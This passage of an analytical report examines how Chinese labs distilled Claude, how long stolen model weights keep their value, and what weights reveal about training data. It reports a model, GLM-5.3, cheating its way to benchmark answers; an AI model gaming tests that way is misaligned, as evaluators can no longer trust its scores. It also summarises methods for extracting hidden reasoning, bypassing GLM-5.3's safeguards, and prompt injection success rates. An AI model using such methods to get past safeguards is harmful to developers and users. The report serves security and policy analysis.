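| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Reasoning |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. These records are for sale because some resellers of Claude access save what their customers write and receive.

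Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic had already complained about it to two US senators in a letter dated 10 June. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Anthropic had by then counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one covered by the later count of 151 million, so the two totals can't be added. But unless the first count missed many exchanges, most of the 151 million came after Anthropic had found the campaign and started banning accounts.

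Anthropic competes with these companies and has pushed for tighter controls on chip sales to China, so it has an interest in making the campaigns look important. Its evidence is strongest on traffic, which it can observe directly. It ordinarily can't see what a company does with the answers afterwards, but it could see some of that work here because some of the companies used Claude for it too. Zhipu had Claude clean up the reasoning it had collected, and SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs.

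### The US warning and the replies

An NSA, CISA and FBI advisory issued on 8 September 2026 named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. Moonshot had allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5.

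In the advisory, the agencies also dispute the $5.6 million training cost that made DeepSeek famous, saying it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies claim only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation, not that it directed it.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Shepparton News reports that DeepSeek, in an earlier reply to similar accusations, said it had trained its V3 model on data collected from the web and had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models. The word "intentionally" matters because the web contains a lot of text copied from ChatGPT. The statement does not cover DeepSeek's later models.

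A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models*. A day after the US advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the claims had no factual or legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide, said that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

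The ministry had responded similarly in the summer, when US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* observes that the ministry flatly denied the distillation and also argued that everyone does it. The second argument has support in the United States. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that defended distillation as an essential technique and asked policymakers to address unlawful extraction through narrower rules. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) describes the split between these companies and OpenAI and Anthropic, which pressed hardest for action. Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells chips to companies that train models of every kind.

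### From exchanges to tokens

Anthropic counts exchanges, but developers measure training data in tokens, so comparing the two requires a guess about the average length of an exchange. A short answer may be a few hundred tokens long, and a long piece of reasoning may be 10,000 or more. The table shows the total for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges at three assumed averages, alongside the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported using for the initial training of its Qwen3 models in 2025.

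| Assumed tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Share of Qwen3's initial training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 151 billion | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 302 billion | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 trillion | 4.2% |

So the largest known campaign would have produced only a small fraction of the text needed to train a model from scratch. But companies use a teacher model's answers mainly in the later stages of training, which take far less data. Alibaba's total is almost 190 times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 student models.

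Some of the exchanges would have been useless for training, and Alibaba used others to get help with its own research. At the middle estimate and the API price of $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, the answers would have cost about $3 million, minus whatever the companies avoided paying by using stolen cards and keys.

Training on the answers would have cost less than buying them. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight for every token, so training a student that uses 32 billion weights per token on 302 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² calculations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion calculations a second would need 40,000 hours, which would cost about $150,000 at the earlier rental price. Reinforcement learning would add to this, because the student has to write many answers for the teacher to judge, but a company that can afford to build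 a serious student can still easily afford the distillation.

### How much distillation explains

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a White House official's claim that these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic made a stronger claim in February, saying that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract. Neither estimated how much the campaigns contributed.

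Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argued in July that nobody knew enough to say. He pointed out that Anthropic's February report attributed the fewest exchanges, 150,000, to DeepSeek, which makes some of China's most powerful models. That looked to him more like the ordinary distillation that Elon Musk had described in court as common among AI companies. He also saw no evidence that distillers were obtaining full hidden reasoning.

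Anthropic's September report weakens both points. It attributes 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and describes how DeepSeek and others recovered reasoning that Claude was supposed to hide. But Sokhansanj's broader doubt still stands. Those exchanges cannot explain models that DeepSeek had already released, and a large number of exchanges shows how much a company wanted the data but doesn't measure how much the data helped.

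The timing of Kimi K3's release suggests a limit on how much Moonshot could have copied from Fable 5. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, at most about six weeks after Fable 5 first went on sale in June. That was too little time to build a frontier model around Fable 5's answers, but enough to refine an existing model with them. This fits the advisory's claim, as Caixin Global relays it, that Moonshot used the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Moonshot must already have had a strong model, though earlier American models may have helped it build that one.

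American APIs are also no longer the only source of good teacher models for distillation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models can serve as teachers, and may be easier to distil because developers can modify them. If an open-weight model was trained on Claude's outputs, a company that distils it may get some of Claude's abilities without ever opening an account with Anthropic.

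DeepSeek tested the same 32-billion-weight model with and without a teacher, and it scored about 26 points higher on competition mathematics with one. Experiments like this could settle how much distillation helps, but here a small model was learning from a much larger one. A company at the frontier would probably gain less because it already has large models and skilled staff. The evidence suggests that distillation is a real shortcut, particularly in coding and reasoning, but doesn't fully explain China's progress.

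### Defences and ways around them

Developers try to stop distillation by finding the accounts used for it, but accounts are easy to replace. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban them together, and it can ask suspicious users to prove their identity.

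The agencies also suggest that developers quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A student model trained on subtly degraded answers would perform worse, and its makers might not know why. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would also get bad answers, with no way to tell. This is a serious objection, because a detector that wrongly flagged one in every thousand of Anthropic's roughly 40 million small customers would affect 40,000 innocent accounts, more than the number of fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported in February.

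Hiding the reasoning does more to reduce each answer's value to distillers. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning in place of the full text. Distillers have responded by trying to get Claude to reveal the full text. One company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different trick. Nearly all failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

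Moonshot and DeepSeek found a weakness in how Claude keeps track of its reasoning between messages. The API returns a coded reference, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue its earlier reasoning. The two companies saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning in new conversations. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began preventing new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before the reasoning, a common way to make the model reveal that reasoning.

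OpenAI had a related problem with compaction, a process that condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) reported on 26 October that researchers at Xint had found a flaw in this process that let them move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Both cases involved features that carry reasoning forward for legitimate users. For models to work on long tasks, developers have to store the reasoning somewhere, and distillers can attack each place it is stored.

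Safeguards against misuse can also protect a model from distillation. Zhipu tried to distill Fable 5's hacking skills before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, but gave up because the filters spoiled so many of the answers. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models' safeguards were weaker.

### A distilled copy and stolen weights

A student model learns best what its developers ask the teacher about, while stolen weights contain everything the teacher learned, including abilities nobody has thought to test. The student and the stolen weights also differ in cost and in how long they stay current.

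| | Distilled copy | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Can come close in the areas covered, with gaps elsewhere | All of the original's |
| What the taker needs first | A good base model, training chips and skilled staff | A way into the developer's systems, and chips to run the model |
| Material for further training | Text, and any reasoning the API reveals | Text, full reasoning, every token's probability and the internal calculations |
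| Limits on use of the teacher | Price, filters and bans | The thief's own chips |
| Keeping up with new models | Possible with each release | Needs another theft |
| Legal risk | Disputed | High |

For a company that sells its own models, the last two rows are strong reasons to prefer distillation. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, whereas a stolen copy of the weights would have stayed the same. Sokhansanj also thinks US courts would be very unlikely to treat distillation as theft of trade secrets, although using false accounts to get around a ban might violate computer fraud law. Breaking into a developer's servers to copy its weights would be much more clearly illegal.

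A thief who has the weights can also distil the model, under far better conditions than an API customer. The developer can't observe the distillation or ban the thief, who sees the model's full reasoning instead of a summary. The thief can also have the student model write its own answers and use the teacher model's probabilities to correct every token, whereas an API customer would get at best a written judgement.

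Stealing the weights would save a modest amount of money. To produce 302 billion tokens in the three months of Alibaba's campaign, a thief would need about nine copies of the 25-chip system described earlier, each handling 100 requests at once. At the earlier estimate of $5.66 per million tokens, the output would cost about $1.7 million, compared with $3 million through the API. The thief would also have to pay for the intrusion, so the main benefits would be better material and secrecy.

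The thief could also remove the teacher's refusals and then train a smaller model on the subjects that the API blocks. Someone distilling through the API can't do this directly, but blocking those subjects doesn't always prevent a student from gaining dangerous abilities. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help a student gain such abilities in biology and hacking even when the teacher's answers contain little about either, because better general reasoning carries over to both. The student would still lack specialised knowledge that was in neither its own training data nor the teacher's answers.

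Restricting access to a model seems to have prevented distillation so far. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. But a company that distils Fable 5 is already learning from the weights Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, except where the filters apply.

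## How long stolen weights keep their value

A rival can wait instead of stealing or distilling a closed model, because someone usually publishes an open-weight model of similar ability within months. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model to equal it.

### Measuring the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. He chose it because the company's main index changes its tests from one version to the next. For each major open-weight model, he looked back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

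On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. On the day of release, the lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

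A stolen model can stay ahead for longer than these figures suggest. Fable 5 was released on 9 June, and Raschka's dates imply that it scored below 337, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken it by 4 November at the latest. Someone who stole Fable 5 on its release day could therefore have kept an advantage over open-weight models for up to 148 days. Kimi's lag is shorter because it is measured from the release of Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach Kimi's level.

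Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, after allowing for uncertainty in the scores on its Capabilities Index. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly ahead. To judge significance, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's.

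The choice of rule can matter even more for a single model. OpenAI put o3 on its API on 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI scores it at 147.3. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, published 100 days later, scored 145.8, which was probably close enough to count as a match under the looser rule. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December, still short of the stricter rule. Kimi K2.5 passed o3 with 148.2 on 27 January 2026, 286 days after o3's release. A thief who stole o3 on release day would therefore have kept an advantage for about three months under the looser rule and up to nine under the stricter one.

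### Why the figures differ

Results for two open-weight models from the first half of 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, show how much the measured lag behind the frontier depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb, uses Artificial Analysis's main index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on general subjects and hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers two kinds of hacking test.

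| Test | Lag of GLM-5.2 | Lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's main index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| Hacking (CAISI) | About 4 months | Not tested |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months | 5 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | About 6 months | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |

AISI's short tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Its simulated attacks require a model to complete a whole break-in. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks, and because it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track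 of a long job. Still, a thief who wants a model to run whole attacks would care more about the longer test.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also focuses on long tasks. It uses data from METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months, and the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At any moment, then, the best closed model can handle tasks longer than the best open-weight model can by a factor of:

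**2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74**

Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task. An open-weight model 4.4 months behind it would have the same chance of completing a task of about 7 hours.

Public scores probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot study. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. Models can also score well by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, doing this.

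It is also unclear whether the lag is getting shorter. AISI found that the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's figure for the general lag rose slightly, from an average of 3 months up to October 2025 to 4 months in early 2026. Comparisons over longer periods are even less reliable because models become too capable for older tests, which is why SemiAnalysis, a research firm, uses different benchmarks for different eras.

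### Hacking

The latest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking is longer than Raschka's estimate of the general lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the group's hacking index and scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI built the index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write code to exploit a flaw, so it is a weaker measure of whether a model can plan and complete an attack. The estimate also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

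Zhipu had aimed for this ability, letting GLM-5.3 practise finding flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues soon got past these safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026).

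Fasano and colleagues concluded that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete exploits without human help, like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. The two models may not be equal, and *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as approaching Mythos Preview.

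Moonshot made the opposite choice with Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed material about cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. An open-weight model can therefore match a stolen one in general ability but still be worse at the tasks the thief wants it for.

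Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement in this case. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in. The gap could be wider in biology, where filtering the training data has worked better, but none of these lag figures covers biology.

### A timeline of theft

Suppose a developer uses a model internally for three months and then releases it, and an open-weight model matches it three months later. The thief's head start over people who rely on open-weight models is:

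**head start = months until release + open-weight lag**

A thief who steals the model on the day the developer finishes it gets a head start of six months, or three if the theft happens on release day. If the thief wants the model for hacking, a lag of 6.5 months is more realistic.

| Time of theft | Head start with a 3-month lag | Head start with a 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer finishes the model | 6 months | 9.5 months |
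| On release day | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| Two months after release | 1 month | 4.5 months |
| Four months after release | None | 2.5 months |

By release day, the thief has lost half of the head start in the general case and about a third in the hacking case. This is because three months have passed, and the loss would have been the same if the developer had kept the model secret. Release can speed up the loss afterwards if it lets open-weight developers distil the model.

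In practice, how long developers use a model internally before giving outsiders access varies widely. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after its own staff began using it. The weights of GLM-5.3 were due around 28 August. Epoch AI dates o3's publication to 20 December 2024, so OpenAI had some version of the model by that date, almost four months before o3 reached the API. The table uses the stricter rule for when an open-weight model caught up with o3.

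| Model | Before release | From release to a comparable open-weight model | Total head start | Share gone by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, for hacking | 1.4 months | 4.7 months | 6.1 months | About 23% |
| o3, for general use | At least 3.8 months | Up to 9.4 months | About 13 months | At least 29% |

For Mythos Preview, "release" means the start of restricted access, since the public never got the model. In both examples, a thief who waited until release could still have gained most of the head start. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and a longer internal period would change the result. With a three-month lag, a model held back for six months, as GPT-4 was, would lose two-thirds of its head start before release.

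### What the timeline leaves out

The timeline compares stolen weights only with open-weight models. Once the model is available by API, a thief has no head start over API customers, except for work that the API refuses or that the thief must hide from the developer.

A thief also needs time and computing power to use the weights. If it takes two months to find chips, set up the model and remove its refusals, a three-month head start shrinks to one month.

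A weaker open-weight model may be the better choice if it is much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one attempt with Opus costs as much as about 71 with V4-Pro. The real difference could be smaller because a thief would pay for chips rather than the API price. Extra attempts also don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

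Some misuse requires only a fixed level of ability, as Nevo pointed out. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes in its Firefox browser before the fixes reach users, and the researchers had GLM-5.3 work out from that code what flaws the fixes repaired. For about $1,000 each, it built working attacks on six Firefox releases. Visiting a web page in a vulnerable version was enough to let an attacker read files on the user's computer. GLM-5.3 did this even though it was months behind the best closed models.

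Once GLM-5.3 was available, nobody needed to steal a model for this purpose. So for a task with a fixed requirement, the head start can end well before an open-weight model matches the stolen one. Suppose a task requires a score of 330 on the index that Raschka used. Fable 5.2 leads the index with 368, and no open-weight model has matched it, but Kimi K3.1 Pro already meets the requirement with 337.

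In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thinks this applies to much of organised cybercrime. He argues that most of that work does not depend on any one difficult task, but that a private AI agent that could help with many tasks might transform it. On this view, criminals gained more from a good model they could run themselves than they would have from the best model.

The harm a thief can do with a head start also depends on how well prepared everyone else is. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument that a leak of Mythos in April would have sped up existing risks rather than created a new kind of danger. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights. Disclosures of critical software flaws then surged in October. At the end of that month, Lambert still largely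 held his view but said he was nervous about it.

GLM-5.3's quiet first month is weak evidence about what a leak in April would have done. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, security teams with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A thief with the weights in April could have searched for those flaws before anyone had fixed them, so the first months of a head start in hacking may be worth much more than the last.

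### Whether the lag would last

Several companies that publish leading open-weight models also distilled Claude on a large scale. If American developers managed to stop this, open-weight models' lag behind closed ones would probably grow, but it is unclear how fast. Suppose open-weight models now improve as quickly as closed ones, but would improve at 80 percent of that speed without distillation. The lag would then grow by a fifth of a month every month, from three months to 5.4 after a year. At 95 percent, it would reach only 3.6 months.

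Zhipu's training method for GLM-5.3 suggests that the effect would be smaller in hacking. Software can check whether a model has broken into a practice system, so the model can learn from its own attempts without a teacher. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) also disputes a White House memorandum's claim that distilled models do not replicate the full performance of the originals, citing the hacking ability of an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.1, as a counterexample. If he is right, Zhipu's own work contributed a good deal, and the company could continue it without access to Claude.

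Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training models continuously on feedback from users. A company that publishes its weights sees little of how people use the copies they download. The article treats the long-term gap between open and closed models as mainly economic, since developers need revenue to pay for further training.

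The lag would change more abruptly if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. All the major open-weight releases that *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists for February to August 2026 are Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available, but the lag would grow until another developer published a better model. If American open-weight models stayed as far behind as Ergo was at its release, they would match Fable 5.1 in late February 2027, and the lag would then be about six months instead of three. In the general example, a thief would have a head start of nine months by stealing the weights at completion, or six months by stealing them on release day.

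Some Chinese developers already withhold the weights of some models. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only by API. Zhipu's two-week delay suggests that safety concerns could also lead companies to withhold weights. But Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted release of Mythos and argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Mozilla notes that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

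If Chinese companies stopped releasing model weights, theft would become more valuable mainly to criminals and to states without strong AI developers, because the best model they could otherwise run privately would be older. Chinese intelligence agencies could presumably still use Chinese companies' unpublished models, so their reasons for stealing an American one would change much less.

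## What a thief learns by studying the weights

A thief can study stolen weights or build on them, as well as run them. A rival company could study them to learn how the developer designed the model and what data went into it. A hacker could search them for weaknesses in the developer's live service, and a state could use them as the starting point for a model of its own. Offering a model by API reduces these gains only a little, because the API exposes few of the model's internals. Open-weight models of similar design reduce them more, since anyone can study those for free.

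### The model's design

A weight file stores the weights in tensors, which are grids of numbers with fixed dimensions. The online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that the file lists every tensor's size and probably a useful name for it. Suppose a thief finds a tensor of 200,000 by 16,000 numbers. It probably has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary, which would mean the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and the model's width is 16,000. If other tensors have names numbered from 0 to 79, the model probably has 80 layers. If each layer contains 64 tensors of the same shape, these are probably "experts", parts of the network that each process only some of the tokens.

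The dimensions don't show how many experts process each token, or which activation function the model uses (a simple calculation applied to the numbers inside each layer). A thief could try the standard options and keep whichever gave sensible answers, but an unusual design would be much harder to work out. One contributor guessed that rebuilding a model from a list of named tensors could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the model contained. Even Google's open-weight Gemma took considerable effort to get working properly, despite a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code. But someone who can steal the weights can probably steal part of the code too, which would make the architecture fairly easy to work out.

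The file reveals much less about how the developer trained the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide a developer's know-how into three kinds and note that weights can reveal some of it. They do not say how much, so the table's last column is an inference from what a weight file contains.

| Kind of know-how | Examples | What the weights show |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during the main training | Architecture, choice of data, training algorithms | Most of the architecture, little of the rest |
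| Improving the trained model | Learning from human ratings, efficient fine-tuning | The result, but seldom the method |
| Running the model | Faster serving software, prompts, tools | Almost nothing |

The know-how that the weights don't reveal is valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that learned nothing new for two years would need eight times as much computing power as one that kept up, because the requirement would have halved three times. A rival that stole only the weights would still have to discover or steal most of the methods behind such gains.

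Those methods are also harder to guard, as Brundage argued. At SL2 and above, a developer keeps its weights on servers and off employees' laptops, but it can't confine know-how that way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing know-how, 38 of them from RAND's earlier study of weights. The six new ones include drawing researchers out in conversation, reading their screens and recruiting former employees. At the highest level of protection, nobody could work on more than one of the most sensitive projects, and staff might have to live on site.

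A developer might reasonably protect its weights more strongly than its know-how if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. But it can't protect its know-how while neglecting the weights, because the weights contain some of that know-how.

Banerjee's claim that a rival would learn little from the weights beyond the architecture holds up well for design and training methods. Outsiders can already infer a little about a released model's design from its speed and answers, and some ideas, such as having a model reason before it answers, become obvious once a product is on sale. They can learn much more from open-weight models, because anyone can inspect those designs, which are only a few months behind the frontier. A thief would learn something important about design only if the closed model used an idea that open-weight developers had not found.

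### The training data

The claim is less certain for training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would reproduce the examples used to teach it skills such as mathematics and following instructions. Companies often keep these examples secret for competitive advantage. The researchers used OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, so they could check the results.

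Researchers gave the 13-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 little more than the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Developers introduce this marker in the later stages of training, so the model tends to produce text resembling the examples used in those stages. They collected a million samples and compared them with the 939,000 training examples from one of those stages.

Comparing meaning found at least ten times as many copies as comparing wording, which found almost none. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice mathematics question but changed the incorrect options. The altered question is as useful as the original to a rival that wants training material, but it scored only 0.70 for similarity of wording, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for a copy. It scored 0.99 for similarity of meaning.

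The researchers then trained one 7-billion-weight model on the original examples and another on about 930,000 extracted ones. The table shows the models' scores, in percent, on four of the eight tests.

| Test | Original examples | Extracted examples |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
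| Following precise instructions (IFE) | 66.2 | 50.3 |

On the other four tests, the second model was ahead of the first or within half a point of it. This doesn't prove that the researchers recovered most of the original data. The extracted text came from a larger model that had already finished this stage of training, so it would probably have been useful even if none of it copied a real example. The researchers also filtered it with Google's Gemini 2.5. Either way, a rival gets a ready-made set of training examples.

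The method also recovered questions used in reinforcement learning, some word for word. This surprised the researchers, because there is no obvious reason why reinforcement learning would make a model memorise the questions. But the questions may be only a small part of what a rival needs at the frontier. For instance, training in Zhipu's practice environments doesn't enable GLM-5.3 to reproduce the software behind them.

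A thief who steals two versions of a model can learn more by comparing them, because training on a document moves the weights in a direction that depends on the document. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how fine-tuning had moved a model's weights, then searched public text for documents that would together move them the same way.

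To see how this works, imagine a model with only two weights, which fine-tuning changed by 3 and 1. Training on document A would change them by 2 and 1, and training on document B by −1 and 2. Multiplying the matching changes and adding the results gives each document a score:

**A: (2 × 3) + (1 × 1) = 7**

**B: (−1 × 3) + (2 × 1) = −1**

Document A moves the weights in roughly the right direction, so it is the better choice.

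Morris and colleagues trained new models on the documents they selected. A model trained this way sorted 80 percent of news stories into the right topic, compared with about 65 percent for one trained on random documents and 88 percent for one trained on the real data. The method did less well on film reviews, getting 64 percent right, compared with 55 percent for random documents and 81 percent for the real data. The model in these tests had 355 million weights, and a frontier model may have thousands of times more.

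*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, to estimate what share of the new data came from each source. Its average error was as low as 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, two small, older models. If the method worked on frontier models, a rival could learn roughly how a developer balances, say, programming and mathematics in its fine-tuning data. But both methods need the weights from both before and after fine-tuning, so a thief who copied only the finished model could use neither.

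Releasing a model by API exposes little of its training data directly. Barbero and colleagues' method requires controlling the marker, which API customers normally can't do, although the researchers don't rule out a way around this. Release can still expose the data indirectly, because a model's ordinary answers can also repeat it. The researchers conclude that a company distilling a model is partly training on the original developer's data. A rival that already distils on the scale of Alibaba's campaign would therefore gain less from using stolen weights to extract that data.

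### Internal documents

Banerjee pointed out that a model trained on its developer's own documents could reveal more valuable secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a related risk inside companies, where a programming assistant with broad access to the company's code might suggest code to employees who aren't allowed to see it. They recommend controlling the use of sensitive know-how as training data, starting at the second of their five levels of protection.

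An assistant can answer questions about internal code if it was trained on the code or can look it up. Stolen weights contain only what the model learned in training, since the files it looks up are stored elsewhere. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could get GitHub's Copilot Chat to leak source code from private projects. That attack exploited the assistant's access to the files, so someone with only the weights could not have repeated it.

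A model trained on secret documents may not have memorized them all. Barbero and colleagues found that OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce examples that appeared often or resembled text from earlier in its training. A thief would therefore have a better chance of recovering a training method described in dozens of internal documents than one described in a single memo. The thief might also struggle to tell a real secret from something plausible that the model made up.

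Open-weight models would not give a thief the company's secrets, because they were not trained on its documents. Releasing a model that was trained on them would make the secrets easier to reach, since customers could question it too, so a developer has good reason to keep such a model internal.

### Attacks on the live service

Stolen weights could also help someone attack the developer's customers. Many customers now use AI agents that read emails and web pages. In an attack called prompt injection, someone can hide instructions in such a page to make the agent do something its user doesn't want, such as forwarding private messages.

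Seeing a model's internals may help less with prompt injection than one would expect. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared an automated attack that used the internals of a small open-weight model with one that only sent requests and read the replies. The attack using the internals succeeded about 24 percent of the time, and the other about 45 percent. The researchers think the first method struggled because its search was unstable with the computing power available. A thief with more computing power or a better method might do better, but the result suggests that someone without the weights can already attack a model effectively.

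The weights would still let a thief practise attacks in private. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, 0.5 percent of attempts succeeded, or one in 200. A developer might notice a customer making 200 attempts, but a thief could make them on a stolen copy and use only the successful attack on the live service. That attack would still have to get past any filters that run outside the model.

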